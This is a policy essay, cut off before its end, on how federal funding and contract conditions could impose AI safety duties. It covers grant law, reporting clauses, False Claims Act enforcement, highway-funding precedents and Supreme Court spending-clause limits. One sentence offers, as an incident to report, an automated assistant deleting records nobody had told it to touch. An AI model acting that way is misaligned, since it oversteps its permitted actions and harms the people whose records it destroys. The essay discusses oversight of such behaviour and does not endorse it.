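# Using federal funding conditions to spread AI safety requirements to states and contractors

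## How federal grants and contracts carry conditions

Federal funding conditions are terms that the United States government attaches to money it grants or spends. A state that accepts a federal grant, or a company that sells software to a federal agency, takes on duties in return. Some of these duties, such as keeping accounts, protect the money. Others serve policy goals only loosely tied to what the money pays for, and Congress and successive presidents have used them to shape conduct that they had not regulated directly. The government could use the same method to impose AI safety requirements, meaning duties to test, document, monitor, secure or report on an AI system in order to prevent harm.

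Federal grants and procurement contracts fall under different bodies of law. A grant gives a state or another recipient the means to carry out a public purpose, while a procurement contract buys goods or services for the government's own use. By statute, an agency must choose the instrument that matches the main purpose of the payment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Grants-in-Aid Administration* (2026). A cooperative agreement is similar to a grant, except that the agency expects to take a substantial part in the work. Official totals usually count the two together.

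Grants to states rest on the Spending Clause of the Constitution, which empowers Congress to tax and spend for the general welfare. Under what is called conditional spending, Congress attaches conditions to the money, within limits set by the Supreme Court, and states may accept or refuse the offer. When the government buys goods or services, it acts more like any other customer and can specify what it wants, under procurement statutes and the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the common rulebook for federal purchasing.

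Congress could, for example, require every state that takes federal money for a benefits programme to test the software that decides claims before relying on it and every year afterwards, checking whether it turns away eligible people. An agency could require a company that sells it a language model to report serious incidents with that model within a few days, such as the theft of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) or an automated assistant deleting records nobody had told it to touch. Similar conditions could impose other duties, such as keeping a record of how a developer trained and tested a system, or giving outside testers access to it.

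### How much money, and who decides where it goes

Federal agencies committed about $1.2 trillion in grants and cooperative agreements in fiscal year 2025, which ended on September 30, 2025, according to the Treasury Department's *Financial Management*, part of the government's annual financial report. That total may still include money that agencies took back when they cancelled grants during the year. Contracts totalled less, at about $793 billion according to the Government Accountability Office's (GAO) *A Snapshot of Government-Wide Contracting for FY 2025* (2026) and $812 billion according to the General Services Administration (GSA). Bloomberg Government's *Defense Contracts' 9% Rise in FY25 Fueled New Government Record* (2026) attributes $521 billion of an $808 billion total to the Defense Department, so a clause that appeared only in defence contracts would still cover nearly two-thirds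 of contract dollars.

Federal money made up 36.1 percent of state government revenue in fiscal 2022, ranging from 22.2 percent in North Dakota to 50.5 percent in Louisiana, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Grants to State and Local Governments* (2025). Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes that states run with federal help, accounted for 56.8 percent of federal grant spending on state and local governments in fiscal 2023, so an AI condition that left out Medicaid would miss more than half of that money.

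An agency's power to add conditions by itself depends on the type of grant. In a formula grant, the statute fixes each state's share by factors such as population or poverty. In a discretionary grant, the agency chooses among applicants, within limits set by Congress, and decides how to score them. It can therefore favour applicants that test their AI systems, if the statute leaves it room to do so. An agency that administers a formula grant has much less leverage, because Congress has already promised each state its share, and adding a new duty will generally require an act of Congress.

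No official figure splits the total this way, and budget officials use "discretionary" differently, to mean programmes that Congress funds through its annual spending bills. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) estimated in *Aid to State and Local Governments*, a chapter of the president's 2025 budget, that 30 percent of grant spending on states and localities would be discretionary in this sense and 70 percent mandatory. But the largest item in the 30 percent is federal highway aid, at $52 billion, and most of that is distributed by formula.

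*Where federal grant money actually goes* (2026), by Granted AI, a company that tracks federal awards, puts block grants (broad-purpose grants, mostly shared out by formula) at 60 percent of fiscal 2024 grant dollars, formula grants at 17 percent, project grants at 19 percent and cooperative agreements at 5 percent. These categories are rough labels from the government's award database. Medicaid alone is 54.3 percent of the total, so it must be counted as a block grant, although the Congressional Research Service classes it as a grant for a narrow purpose. The project and cooperative categories also include disaster aid and a $24.4 billion broadband programme that Congress divided among the states by formula. Agencies therefore probably award less than a quarter of grant dollars at their own discretion.

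### From a statute to a state

For the benefits software, Congress would write the testing duty into the statute that authorises the programme. Regulations rank below that statute, followed by the agency's guidance and the terms of each award, and all of them must comply with it. OMB's Uniform Guidance, a set of government-wide rules on managing grants, has the same authority as a programme's own regulations, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants*.

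An agency may add its own conditions only to the extent that a statute authorizes them. In 2025 the Transportation Department tried to require its grant recipients to help enforce federal immigration law. States sued, and that November a federal district court in Rhode Island held the condition unlawful, partly because the statutes behind the grants gave the department no such power. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, describes the ruling and adds that higher courts might not uphold it. Without statutory authority, a grant condition requiring states to test AI would face the same objection.

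After Congress passes the statute, the agency fills in details that Congress seldom settles, such as which programs count as deciding a claim, how many past cases the state must run through the software, and what error rate is too high. Much of the condition's strength depends on these details. For a competitive grant, the agency then publishes a notice of funding opportunity that lists the requirements and how applications will be scored. For a formula grant, it calculates each state's amount.

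Next the agency sends the state a notice of award, a legally binding offer that sets out the sum and the terms. If the state accepts, the testing duty becomes part of an agreement it chose to enter. A state official must usually also sign a certification that the state meets the terms, and the state then files regular reports on its spending and performance.

If the state skips the test, the agency's possible responses range from extra monitoring to a bar on future awards, according to the Congressional Research Service. Under the Uniform Guidance, an agency may also hold back payments, refuse to cover particular costs, or end the award. The heavier penalties are awkward here because stopping the money for a benefits programme would hurt the claimants the test was supposed to protect, and state officials know the agency is aware of this.

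States usually buy such software from vendors rather than write it themselves, and they often pass grant money on to counties or other bodies that run part of the programme. Federal agencies have no direct legal relationship with these recipients, as GAO's *Grants Management* (2026) points out, so the state has to make sure they comply. The testing duty binds the vendor only if the state writes it into the purchase contract.

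### From a presidential order to a signed clause

The duty to report incidents would start from a statute or, more quickly, from an executive order. If the president ordered agencies to buy language models only from developers that report serious incidents, OMB would turn the order into a memorandum to agency heads, with definitions and deadlines. The order and the memorandum would bind the agencies but not the developers.

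Agencies belong to the executive branch and take instructions from the president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), but software companies do not. A company's obligations to the government as a seller come from its contract and from the laws and regulations that apply to it. A developer whose current contract had no reporting clause would therefore not have to report when the memorandum was released. The agency could not add one on its own, since the FAR's standard terms for commercial products allow changes only by written agreement of both sides. Perkins Coie's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, a law firm's note on OMB's two AI memoranda of April 2025, likewise explains that the memoranda bind agencies and affect companies through the purchasing terms that agencies then write.

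The ordinary way to write those terms is a FAR rule. The agencies in charge of the FAR publish a proposal, take public comments, and issue a final text that contains the clause and instructions on when officials must use it. Individual agencies add supplements for their own purchases, such as DFARS for defence and GSAR for the General Services Administration. This process is slow, so an agency in a hurry can use a class deviation, which is permission to depart from the purchasing rules in a class of contracts before any formal rulemaking. The reporting clause could then appear in new contracts within weeks. However, the deviation would cover only the agency that issued it, and a later official could withdraw it about as easily as it was issued.

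Perkins Coie argues that AI directives cannot bind contractors until the FAR and its supplements are changed. That is true of a uniform duty across the government, but a contracting officer, the official with authority to sign for the government, can also negotiate a reporting term into a single contract, and that term binds the seller as firmly as a FAR clause would. The firm makes a stronger point about commercial products, which are favoured by statute and carry lighter compliance duties than custom work. A chatbot sold to both the public and agencies would normally count as commercial, so the drafters of an AI clause would have to extend it to commercial purchases deliberately.

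The agency then puts the clause in the solicitation, the document that invites offers. A company that dislikes the clause can object or choose not to bid. The winning company signs a contract that may cite the clause only by number, without its full text. Since the 1963 Court of Claims decision in *G. L. Christian & Associates v. United States*, judges have also read certain mandatory clauses into contracts from which officials had omitted them.

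Many clauses also require the contractor to include the same terms in its subcontracts, which procurement lawyers call flow-down. For incident reporting, this may matter more than anything else in the clause, because agencies often get AI through a reseller or a consultancy that builds a product on another company's model. If the clause binds only the company that signed the contract, the developer would know about a theft of its model's weights but have no duty to report it, and the company with that duty might never hear of the theft.

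When a contractor violates a contract clause, the agency can demand a correction, withhold payment, or record the failure in a performance file that other agencies consult before they buy. It can also terminate the contract and, in serious cases, debar the company from federal work. These threats are more credible when the agency can easily replace the product.

### Checking compliance, and the penalty for lying

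The cheapest way to check compliance is an attestation, a signed statement by the recipient that it complies. Attestations cost the government almost nothing, even with thousands of recipients, but the signer has both the best information about compliance and the strongest motive to distort it.

Government audits are the next level of oversight. Agency staff review reports and visit sites, and each agency's inspector general can investigate on its own initiative. Under the Single Audit Act, a grant recipient that spends $1 million or more of federal award money in a year must also submit an audit, in which auditors test its internal controls and look for serious breaches of the award terms. An auditor could fairly easily establish that a state had run the test on the benefits software and kept the results, but judging the quality of the test takes statistical skill that a financial audit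 team may not have.

In a third-party assessment, an independent, accredited assessor examines the recipient, often before it can win an award. The Defense Department has adopted this method for contractors' cybersecurity. The method requires enough assessors to meet demand and a written standard precise enough for two assessors to reach the same verdict. It works better for some duties than others. For example, an assessor can inspect a developer's procedure for reporting incidents but is unlikely to find an incident the developer never logged.

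The False Claims Act backs up all three checks. It makes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money liable for up to three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard and deliberate ignorance. Suppose the developer certifies that it has reported every serious incident, while its security team knows of one that it kept back. Each monthly invoice it then sends the agency could count as a false claim. Private whistleblowers may sue on the government's behalf and keep up to 30 percent of what it recovers, which gives engineers inside a company a financial reason to come forward. The Justice Department has already used the Act against contractors over their cybersecurity promises.

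The False Claims Act punishes false statements, so a developer that tests its model badly but describes the test honestly does not violate it. The false statement must also be material to the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court said that if the government pays in full despite knowing of a violation, that is very strong evidence that the violation was not material. An agency that knowingly accepts late incident reports for a year and keeps paying in full may therefore lose its best sanction against them.

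The Supreme Court held in 2000 that whistleblowers cannot use the False Claims Act to sue a state, so the practical threat to a state that falsely certifies its benefits software is the loss of grant money. The software vendor can still face triple damages under the Act if it gives the state invented test results and the state pays it with federal funds.

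## Highway money and state laws on drinking, speed and helmets, 1966–2005

Congress's best-known use of grant conditions is in highway funding. Every state depends on federal highway aid, and because formulas divide that aid, a state can calculate in advance how much it would lose by refusing a condition. Between 1966 and 2000, Congress used this money to get states to adopt four rules: helmets for all motorcyclists, a top speed of 55 miles per hour, a drinking age of 21, and a blood-alcohol limit of 0.08 percent for drivers. Nearly every legislature complied each time. The effect on drivers varied much more, and many states dropped the helmet and speed rules once Congress lifted the condition.

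| Condition | Highway money at risk | Deadline | States that complied | After the condition ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helmets for all riders | 10 percent of construction funds | January 1969 | 47 by July 1975 | 27 had repealed or weakened their laws by 1979 |
| 55 mph speed limit | Approval of all federally aided projects | March 1974 | All 50 by the deadline | 32 raised their limits by the end of 1996 |
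| Drinking age of 21 | 5 percent, then 10; now 8 | October 1986 | 43 by October 1986, all by July 1988 | Still in force |
| 0.08 blood-alcohol limit | 2 percent, rising to 8 | October 2003 | All by the end of 2004 | Still in force |

### Motorcycle helmets

The Highway Safety Act of 1966 let the Secretary of Transportation set standards for state safety programmes and withhold a tenth of a state's federal highway construction money if the state ignored them. In 1967, a helmet law covering every motorcycle rider became one of the standards. According to GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, all but three states had complied by 1975.

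In 1976 Congress removed the power to penalise states over helmet laws. By 1979, according to Livingston, an official at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), 27 states had repealed their helmet laws or limited them to riders under 18. Motorcycle deaths rose from 3,312 to 4,850 over the same three years, though these figures are not adjusted for the number of people riding.

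Congress tried again in 1991 with a milder penalty, which moved some of a state's highway money into safety programmes, but repealed it in 1995. The number of states with universal helmet laws fell after each repeal and stood at 20 in the late 2000s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Motorcycle Safety*. A University of Missouri team, whose work the motorcycling site webBikeWorld reported, estimated that there were 615 additional deaths in six states that repealed their laws between 1997 and 2004, after allowing for weather, income, alcohol consumption and other traffic laws. The team also found no statistical difference in deaths between states with partial helmet laws and states with none, so laws covering only teenagers probably prevented few deaths.

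### The national speed limit

The 55 mph limit began as a way to save fuel. After Arab oil producers cut off exports in October 1973, President Nixon asked governors to lower their limits, and 17 states did so to some extent within three weeks. In January 1974 Congress barred the Transportation Department from approving any federally aided highway project in a state with a limit above 55. All 50 states had complied by March 3.

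Road deaths fell from 54,052 in 1973 to 45,196 in 1974, which led Congress to make the speed limit permanent, but people also drove less in 1974. A 1977 GAO review found that state highway officials and the National Safety Council each attributed a little under half of the drop to slower and more even speeds, while General Motors attributed closer to a third. A National Academy of Sciences panel later estimated that the limit had saved 3,000 to 5,000 lives in 1974 and was still saving 2,000 to 4,000 a year in 1983, and that it added a billion hours a year to motorists' time on the road.

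Those savings came even though many drivers broke the limit. In 14 states in 1975, at least three-quarters of vehicles on rural interstates exceeded 55 mph. States had to certify that they enforced the limit, but the only penalty was a halt to all project approvals in the state, and GAO found that state officials doubted Washington would ever impose it. GAO recommended a sliding scale of rewards or penalties.

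In 1978 Congress required states to reach set levels of driver compliance with the 55 mph limit. After a 1981 amendment, a state where more than half of drivers exceeded the limit would lose up to 5 percent of its main highway funds, and up to 10 percent from fiscal 1984. The law set no minimum, and in 1983 an aide to President Reagan asked whether the Secretary could therefore impose a token cut. John Roberts, then a White House lawyer and later Chief Justice, advised against it in *National Maximum Speed Limit* (Roberts 1983), calling the idea a "loophole" that would reward states for passing a speed limit and ignoring it.

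Segal (1987), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, described allegations that states used "creative bookkeeping" by measuring speeds on steep upgrades or parking troopers in plain view beside the equipment. Montana and Nevada fined drivers $5 for travelling at 65 mph. No state lost money for lax enforcement until January 1987, when the department decided to take $510,000 from Arizona, or 1 percent of the state's funds, for speeding in 1984.

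That April Congress let states raise the limit to 65 mph on rural interstates, and 38 did so within the year. States that kept 55 were then more exposed to the penalty, because officials still measured how many drivers broke that limit, while nobody had to monitor roads posted at 65. Massachusetts, Connecticut and Maryland kept 55 on their rural interstates. The Christian Science Monitor's *Drivers Who Speed May Cost States Money* reported in 1990 that the three states, all with strong safety records, could lose up to a tenth of their highway money. Congress cancelled the penalties for fiscal 1990 and 1991, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *National maximum speed limit* (1994), and ordered a new formula that gave more weight to extreme speeding.

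Congress repealed the national speed limit, along with its funding condition, in late 1995. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *The Effect of Increased Speed Limits in the Post-NMSL Era* (1998) compared the 32 states that raised their limits by the end of 1996 with the rest. Interstate deaths in those 32 states were about 350, or 9 percent, higher than earlier trends predicted, while deaths in the other states stayed on trend. These figures covered only the first year and did not account for miles driven, and the increase was statistically significant only in the 11 states that raised their limits earliest. Ten years after repeal, about 40 states had raised their limits, according to a survey reported in FleetOwner's *Speed limit repeal still controversial*.

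### The drinking age, clause by clause

In the early 1970s many states lowered their drinking ages, often from 21 to 18. Studies linked the change to more crashes among young drivers, as Wagenaar and Toomey's *Effects of Minimum Drinking Age Laws* (2002) recounts, and a citizens' campaign pressed states to go back to 21. In January 1983 Congress passed a provision that "strongly encourages" states to ban the sale of alcohol to anyone under 21. It carried no money, and only Alaska, Delaware and Oklahoma raised their age to 21 before July 1984, when President Reagan signed the law that tied highway funds to a drinking age of 21.

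That law is section 158 of title 23, which the U.S. Code's *Title 23—Highways* sets out with its amendments. The Secretary of Transportation divides highway money among the states each October 1, when the federal fiscal year begins, and must withhold a fixed share from any state that lets people under 21 buy alcohol or possess it in public. The share was 5 percent in October 1986 and 10 percent from the following October. It has been 8 percent since fiscal 2012, under an act that also reorganised the highway programmes to which the percentage applies.

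The definition of alcohol covers beer, spirits, and wine of at least half a percent, so a state could not comply by keeping a lower age for weaker drinks, which had been a common compromise. North Carolina, for example, had set the age at 19 for beer and table wine and 21 for stronger drinks. A 1986 amendment made it easier for states to pass the higher age by letting those that acted in time exempt anyone who was already 18 and could already drink legally. Legislators therefore did not have to take the right away from any current voter who had it.

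Congress at first let states recover withheld money by changing their laws, so delay cost them little. States cannot recover money withheld after September 30, 1988.

The penalty dates line up closely with when states raised their drinking ages. Miron and Tetelbaum's *Does the Minimum Legal Drinking Age Save Lives?* lists the month in which each state's current age took effect. By its dates, 19 states already had an age of 21 before July 1984. Eight more made the change in September or October 1986, just as the first penalty fell due. Seven missed that deadline, but only South Dakota and Wyoming still had a lower age when the penalty doubled a year later. Wyoming changed its law in July 1988, less than three months before withheld money became unrecoverable.

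Some legislatures made clear that they were raising the drinking age for the federal money. Seven states, including Colorado, Iowa and Louisiana, provided for repeal if the courts struck down the federal law. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1987. Texas and Kansas wrote clauses that would restore the old drinking age if the federal penalty expired.

Section 158 covers the purchase and public possession of alcohol by people under 21, but not sales to them. Louisiana banned purchases by people under 21 from 1987, but bars and shops could still sell to customers aged 18 to 20 without penalty until the legislature banned such sales in 1995. The state kept its highway money throughout because it had met every requirement in the federal text.

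The next section of the code, section 159, lets states opt out openly. It withholds the same 8 percent from states that do not suspend the driving licences of drug offenders, but a state can keep the money without passing such a law if its governor certifies opposition to it and its legislature adopts a resolution saying the same. The drinking-age law offered no such option, so a reluctant state could only pass the law, lose the money, or look for a gap in the wording.

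### The 0.08 limit

Congress first used rewards to change state drink-driving laws. In 1998 it offered grants to states that made it an offence in itself to drive with a blood-alcohol concentration of 0.08 percent, when most states used 0.10. The sums were small. Alaska's transportation department expected about $348,000 for fiscal 2001 and some $800,000 a year afterwards, according to correspondence in the files of the Alaska Legislature. Fifteen states had such laws at the start of 1998 and 20 at the start of 2001, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Number of States with Different Types of Anti-DUI / DWI Legislation*. The Congressional Research Service listed 21 states where bills had failed in 1997 alone.

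In October 2000 Congress added a penalty for states without a 0.08 law. Starting in October 2003, they would lose 2 percent of certain construction funds, and the share would rise by two points a year to 8 percent. States that passed the law before fiscal 2007 would get everything back. The number of jurisdictions with a 0.08 law had reached 47 by January 2004 and 52 a year later, including the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. The penalty worked better than the grants had, but we cannot tell from the comparison whether states responded to the threat of a loss or to the much larger sum.

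Federal rules allow a state to set a stricter limit than 0.08, and Utah went to 0.05 in 2018. Most states have stayed at 0.08, the limit tied to federal highway money. AAA's *0.05 BAC Per Se* (2026), a brief by the motoring association, urges all of them to adopt 0.05 and estimates that 1,302 fewer people would die each year if they did.

### Did the laws save lives?

In 1999, the economist Thomas Dee produced the standard estimate of how the drinking age affects traffic deaths. He compared traffic deaths among 18- to 20-year-olds in the 48 contiguous states before and after each state changed its law, using data from 1977 to 1992 and adjusting for nationwide changes and each state's own trend. He concluded that raising the drinking age to 21 cut these deaths by at least 9 percent.

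Miron and Tetelbaum rebuilt his data, got nearly the same answer, and extended the series to every state and to 2005. The reduction in deaths was still about 11 percent, or 8 percent after they allowed for miles driven and for 0.08 blood-alcohol laws. Among states that adopted a drinking age of 21 in 1984 or later, the estimated reduction shrank to 5.8 percent and was no longer statistically significant. Among those that adopted it in 1985 or later, it was 0.8 percent. Leaving out only four states that acted early, Illinois, Maryland, Michigan and New Jersey, brought the national figure down to 3.5 percent, also not significant. The gain was brief even in the states that acted early, where deaths fell 16.7 percent in the year of the change but only 5.4 percent in the next two years, which was not statistically significant.

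They concluded that the federal law had saved few lives or none. Their estimates support only a weaker conclusion. The margin of error around the 5.8 percent runs from about 13 percent fewer deaths to slightly more, so it easily includes the 8 percent they found nationally. Their model also shows deaths about 10 percent higher in the states that moved last in the two years after the change. It is hard to see why a higher drinking age would cause that, and deaths in those states seem to have been climbing beforehand, so the model may be reflecting some other difference between the states. The exemption for existing drinkers would also have hidden part of any early benefit in states that used it.

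The federal push may also have reduced deaths by making the drinking age uniform. Lovenheim and Slemrod (2008), cited by Miron and Tetelbaum, found that fatalities rise where a place with a higher drinking age is close to one with a lower age. A uniform age removes the reason to drive across the state line to drink and then drive back, and no state could have produced one alone.

Carpenter and Dobkin compared Americans just under 21 with those just over it, who should be alike in almost everything except their legal access to alcohol. At the 21st birthday, the number of days on which people drank jumped by 21 percent and the death rate by 9 percent, with traffic accidents accounting for part of the rise in deaths. This is good evidence that the law reduces drinking even though many teenagers break it. Miron and Tetelbaum object that a similar jump might appear at any legal drinking age. The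 comparison also pools the whole country, so it cannot show whether the law has as large an effect in the states that adopted it under federal pressure.

Research on the 0.08 limit is similarly divided. Dee estimated in 2001 that these laws cut traffic deaths by about 7 percent. In 2007, Donald Freeman used data through 2004, by which time the federal penalty had led the reluctant states to adopt the limit, and found no effect on deaths. He did find an effect from laws that let officials suspend a drunk driver's licence at once. According to NHTSA, the share of drivers in fatal crashes who were over 0.08 fell steadily from 1982 to 1997, then levelled off just as most states were adopting the limit. This trend cannot show what would have happened without the limit, but it gives little support to claims that the limit had a large effect.

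A funding condition acts directly on legislatures and affects police, courts and drivers indirectly. States that chose a drinking age of 21 on their own may have done so amid public anger about drunk driving, as Miron and Tetelbaum suggest, and may have spent more on enforcing it. States that raised the age to protect their highway budgets had no such reason to enforce it, and section 158 did not require them to.

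Laws passed under federal pressure can still work. Most states passed their helmet laws under threat of losing money, and deaths rose when they repealed them. Police can easily see that a rider has no helmet, but it is much harder to detect a 19-year-old drinking at a private party or a driver whose blood-alcohol level is 0.09 rather than 0.07. The speed limit also saved lives, at least at first, because millions of drivers slowed by a few miles per hour even while breaking it.

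### Why these conditions were easy to check

Each of the four rules required about a sentence of state law. A federal lawyer could check whether Ohio had complied with section 158 by reading its statutes for perhaps an hour. There were only about 50 recipients to check, and each either complied or did not. The 0.08 condition had six requirements, listed in 23 CFR 1225.4, such as a limit no higher than 0.08 and a law that applies to all persons, but an official could still confirm each one from the text of the state's statute.

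Compliance became far harder to check when Congress tried to condition money on how people drove. States had to place monitoring devices, sample traffic on different kinds of road and report the results, and they had a strong incentive to monitor where the results would look good. The Federal Register's *Certification of Speed Limit Enforcement* (1996), the notice that ended the programme, estimated that it removed 93,024 hours of paperwork. The programme had led to few penalties, since Congress or the Department of Transportation had usually found a reason not to impose them.

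As a condition of funding benefits programmes, Congress could require each state to pass a law barring its agencies from using untested AI software to deny claims. One official could check all 50 laws in a week or two. If the condition were instead that the software stop turning away eligible people, someone would have to sample decided claims and work out which refusals were wrong.

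## Supreme Court limits on conditions attached to state grants

The Spending Clause contains no rule about the conditions Congress may attach to federal money, so the limits come from the Supreme Court, mainly from five decisions between 1981 and 2012. These limits restrict Congress only lightly, but agencies and presidents have much less freedom to write their own conditions. Most of the litigation since 2017 has been over conditions that agencies and presidents wrote.

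### Clear notice

Pennhurst was a Pennsylvania institution for people with intellectual disabilities, where a trial judge found that staff often drugged or abused the residents. One resident, Terri Lee Halderman, sued in 1974. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, it depended on a 1975 law that gave states grants for the care of people with developmental disabilities. One section declared that such people have a right to "appropriate treatment" in the setting that least restricts their liberty, and an appeals court had ruled that this section placed an enforceable duty on every state that took the money.

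The Supreme Court reversed in *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981). Justice William Rehnquist compared a federal grant to a contract, which binds a state only if it accepts the terms voluntarily and knowingly. Congress must therefore state its conditions unambiguously. Pennsylvania had received about $1.6 million under the law in 1976, far less than the treatment would have cost, and Rehnquist took this as a sign that Congress meant to encourage the treatment, not require it. He added that Congress may not surprise states with new conditions after they have accepted the money.

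In *Arlington Central School District v. Murphy* (2006), the Court told judges to put themselves in the place of a state official deciding whether to take the funds. Parents who had won a dispute under the federal special-education law wanted their school district to pay for their expert. A congressional committee report supported them, but the Court ruled against them because the statute mentioned only attorneys' fees, and an official reading it would not have expected the extra cost.

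Under these cases, a condition requiring states to test claims software every year, with the test described in the statute, would bind them, but one telling them to use AI "responsibly" in benefits programmes probably would not. People denied benefits by the software might still be unable to enforce the testing requirement. In *Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic* (2025), the Court held that a Medicaid patient could not sue South Carolina for excluding a clinic from the programme, because Congress had not clearly given patients a right to enforce in court. Claimants could sue over untested software only if the statute clearly gave them that right.

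### The Dole test

South Dakota allowed 19-year-olds to buy beer with up to 3.2 percent alcohol, and it sued to keep both that rule and its highway money. It relied on the Twenty-first Amendment, which ended Prohibition and gave states broad control over alcohol. The state lost *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that the condition was valid even if Congress had no power to set a drinking age directly, because South Dakota remained free to refuse.

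Rehnquist's opinion combined earlier rulings into what lawyers now call the *Dole* test. The spending must serve the general welfare, and judges should largely defer to Congress on what does. The condition must be clear, as in *Pennhurst*, and must relate to the federal interest in the programme being funded. It must not conflict with another part of the Constitution, by which Rehnquist meant that Congress may not pay a state to act unconstitutionally, for instance by inflicting cruel punishments. The offer must also not be so strong that pressure becomes compulsion, a phrase from a 1937 case on unemployment insurance.

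The Court upheld the drinking-age law on every point. Relatedness was easy to decide because South Dakota had never argued that drinking ages were unrelated to highways. Rehnquist wrote that federal highways exist partly for safe travel between states, and that unequal drinking ages gave young people a reason to drive across a state line to drink. He declined to say how loose the connection could become before a condition failed. On compulsion, he called the penalty, 5 percent of certain highway funds, "relatively mild encouragement". He also refused to treat a condition as coercive just because nearly every state had complied.

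Justice Sandra Day O'Connor accepted the test but thought the law failed it. In her view, a condition had to govern how a state spends the federal money, and any other condition was a regulation. Congress could require that the highways it paid for be safe, but it could not use them as a reason to control who buys beer, since most of the teenagers affected were not about to drive on an interstate and most drunk drivers were not teenagers. Otherwise, she warned, Congress could regulate almost any part of a state's social or economic life because it had some effect on road use. Justice William Brennan dissented separately, on the narrower ground that the Twenty-first Amendment reserved the drinking age to the states.

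### Why Congress cannot simply give the order

Congress needs funding conditions largely because it cannot command the states, a limit the Supreme Court set in *New York v. United States* (1992), with O'Connor writing for the majority. Few states wanted a dump for low-level radioactive waste, such as contaminated hospital equipment, so a 1985 law pushed each state to arrange for disposal of its own. States that met the deadlines received payments out of surcharges on waste shipments. States that missed them paid more to use other states' dumps and could eventually lose access. A state that still had no solution by 1996 had to take ownership of the waste or pay for the damage its waste producers suffered.

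The Court upheld the payments as an ordinary funding condition and also upheld the access rule. It struck down the ownership rule because a state had no way to decline it. O'Connor wrote that Congress may not commandeer a state legislature by ordering it to enact or run a federal programme. She reasoned partly that when Congress commands, voters blame state officials for a decision that federal officials made, whereas a state that can refuse an offer has at least made its own choice.

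*Printz v. United States* (1997) extended the ban to federal orders to state and local officers. The Brady Act had required local police chiefs and sheriffs to make a reasonable effort to check the backgrounds of handgun buyers until a national system was ready. Two sheriffs challenged the requirement and won by five votes to four. O'Connor noted in a concurrence that Congress could keep the checks going by contracting with the states for them. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), a case about a state law allowing sports betting, the Court added that Congress cannot forbid a state legislature to pass a law.

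Judges still enforce the ban. In 2026, Boston, whose policy limits when city officials work with immigration agents, won in court (Grawert 2026, *Court Says Local Police Can't Be Forced to Spend Resources*). New York City also won that year, on the same Tenth Amendment ground as many cities before it (Somin 2026, *Trump Loses Another Sanctuary City Case*).

Congress could not order Ohio to pass a law on AI testing, or order Ohio's inspectors to enforce a federal one against companies. It could regulate the companies itself, and it might also be able to regulate Ohio as a user of AI. In *Reno v. Condon* (2000), the Court upheld limits on what states may do with drivers' personal records because the law regulated states as owners of databases and did not require them to regulate anyone else. Under that precedent, a federal law requiring every organisation, including private insurers and state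 agencies, to test software before using it to decide claims would have a fair chance of being upheld. If Congress wants a state to legislate or to police others, its main alternative to a direct order is to attach conditions to federal funding.

### Coercion

Until 2012 the Court had never found a federal grant condition coercive. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required states to open Medicaid to nearly all adults under 65 with incomes up to 133 percent of the poverty line. The federal government would pay the full cost at first and 90 percent later. A state that refused could lose all its existing Medicaid funding as well as the new money. Twenty-six states challenged the law.

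In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), usually called *NFIB*, seven justices found this threat unconstitutional. They did so in two separate opinions, one by Chief Justice John Roberts for himself and two others and one by four justices who would have struck down the whole act. Roberts called the threat "a gun to the head". He compared the sums at stake with those in *Dole*:

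| | *Dole* (1987) | *NFIB* (2012) |
|---|---|---|
| What the state had to do | Raise its drinking age to 21 | Extend Medicaid to most low-income adults |
| Share of the grant at risk | 5 percent of certain highway funds | All federal Medicaid funds |
| Share of the state's budget at risk | Less than 0.5 percent | More than 10 percent |
| Outcome | Valid, 7 to 2 | Coercive, 7 to 2 |

The Supreme Court upheld a threat to less than half of one percent of South Dakota's budget in South Dakota v. Dole (1987) and rejected a threat to more than 10 percent of state budgets in NFIB v. Sebelius (2012). Chief Justice John Roberts declined to draw a line between them, writing that "wherever that line may be, this statute is surely beyond it." Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, asked whether a trial judge should measure the number of dollars, their share of the budget, or the state's ability to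 replace them by raising taxes, since states differ on all three. Her question went unanswered, and no Supreme Court decision yet covers a threat to 3 or 7 percent of a state's budget.

Besides the size of the threatened loss, Roberts objected that Congress was using funding for an old programme to force states into what was, in all but name, a new one. States had agreed in the 1960s and later to cover particular groups, such as poor children and disabled people. He thought they could not have foreseen this change, even though the Medicaid statute reserved a right to amend the terms. The condition would have stood had Congress threatened only the new money, and the Court's remedy limited the penalty to that, so states could refuse the expansion and keep the rest of Medicaid. Ten were still refusing in 2025, although the federal government offered to cover 90 percent of the expansion's cost.

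Whether an AI condition is constitutional depends on how Congress attaches it as well as how much money is at risk. Congress could safely attach testing duties to a new grant, such as one that pays states to modernise their benefits systems. It could probably also put a small share of an existing grant at risk. Federal Medicaid money makes up between a tenth and a fifth of a typical state's budget, so a 5 percent penalty would threaten between half a percent and one percent of the budget, close to the level in *Dole*. Threatening all of a state's Medicaid money over a duty that has little to do with Medicaid would be legally dangerous.

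### Conditions that Congress did not write

Congress set the funding terms in *Dole* and *NFIB* by statute. Agencies can act much faster than Congress, so for AI it matters a great deal whether an agency, on its own or on the president's orders, can add a term that Congress left out. Because the spending power belongs to Congress, an agency needs statutory authority to add a term, and an executive order cannot supply that authority.

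In January 2017, President Trump ordered agencies to withhold grants from "sanctuary" jurisdictions, which limit their help with federal immigration enforcement. Judge William Orrick blocked the order in suits by San Francisco and Santa Clara County. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later recalled that he found the order unconstitutionally vague and in violation of the separation of powers, the Spending Clause and the Tenth Amendment. CalMatters (2018) reported that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, affirmed in 2018 because the president needed authority from Congress.

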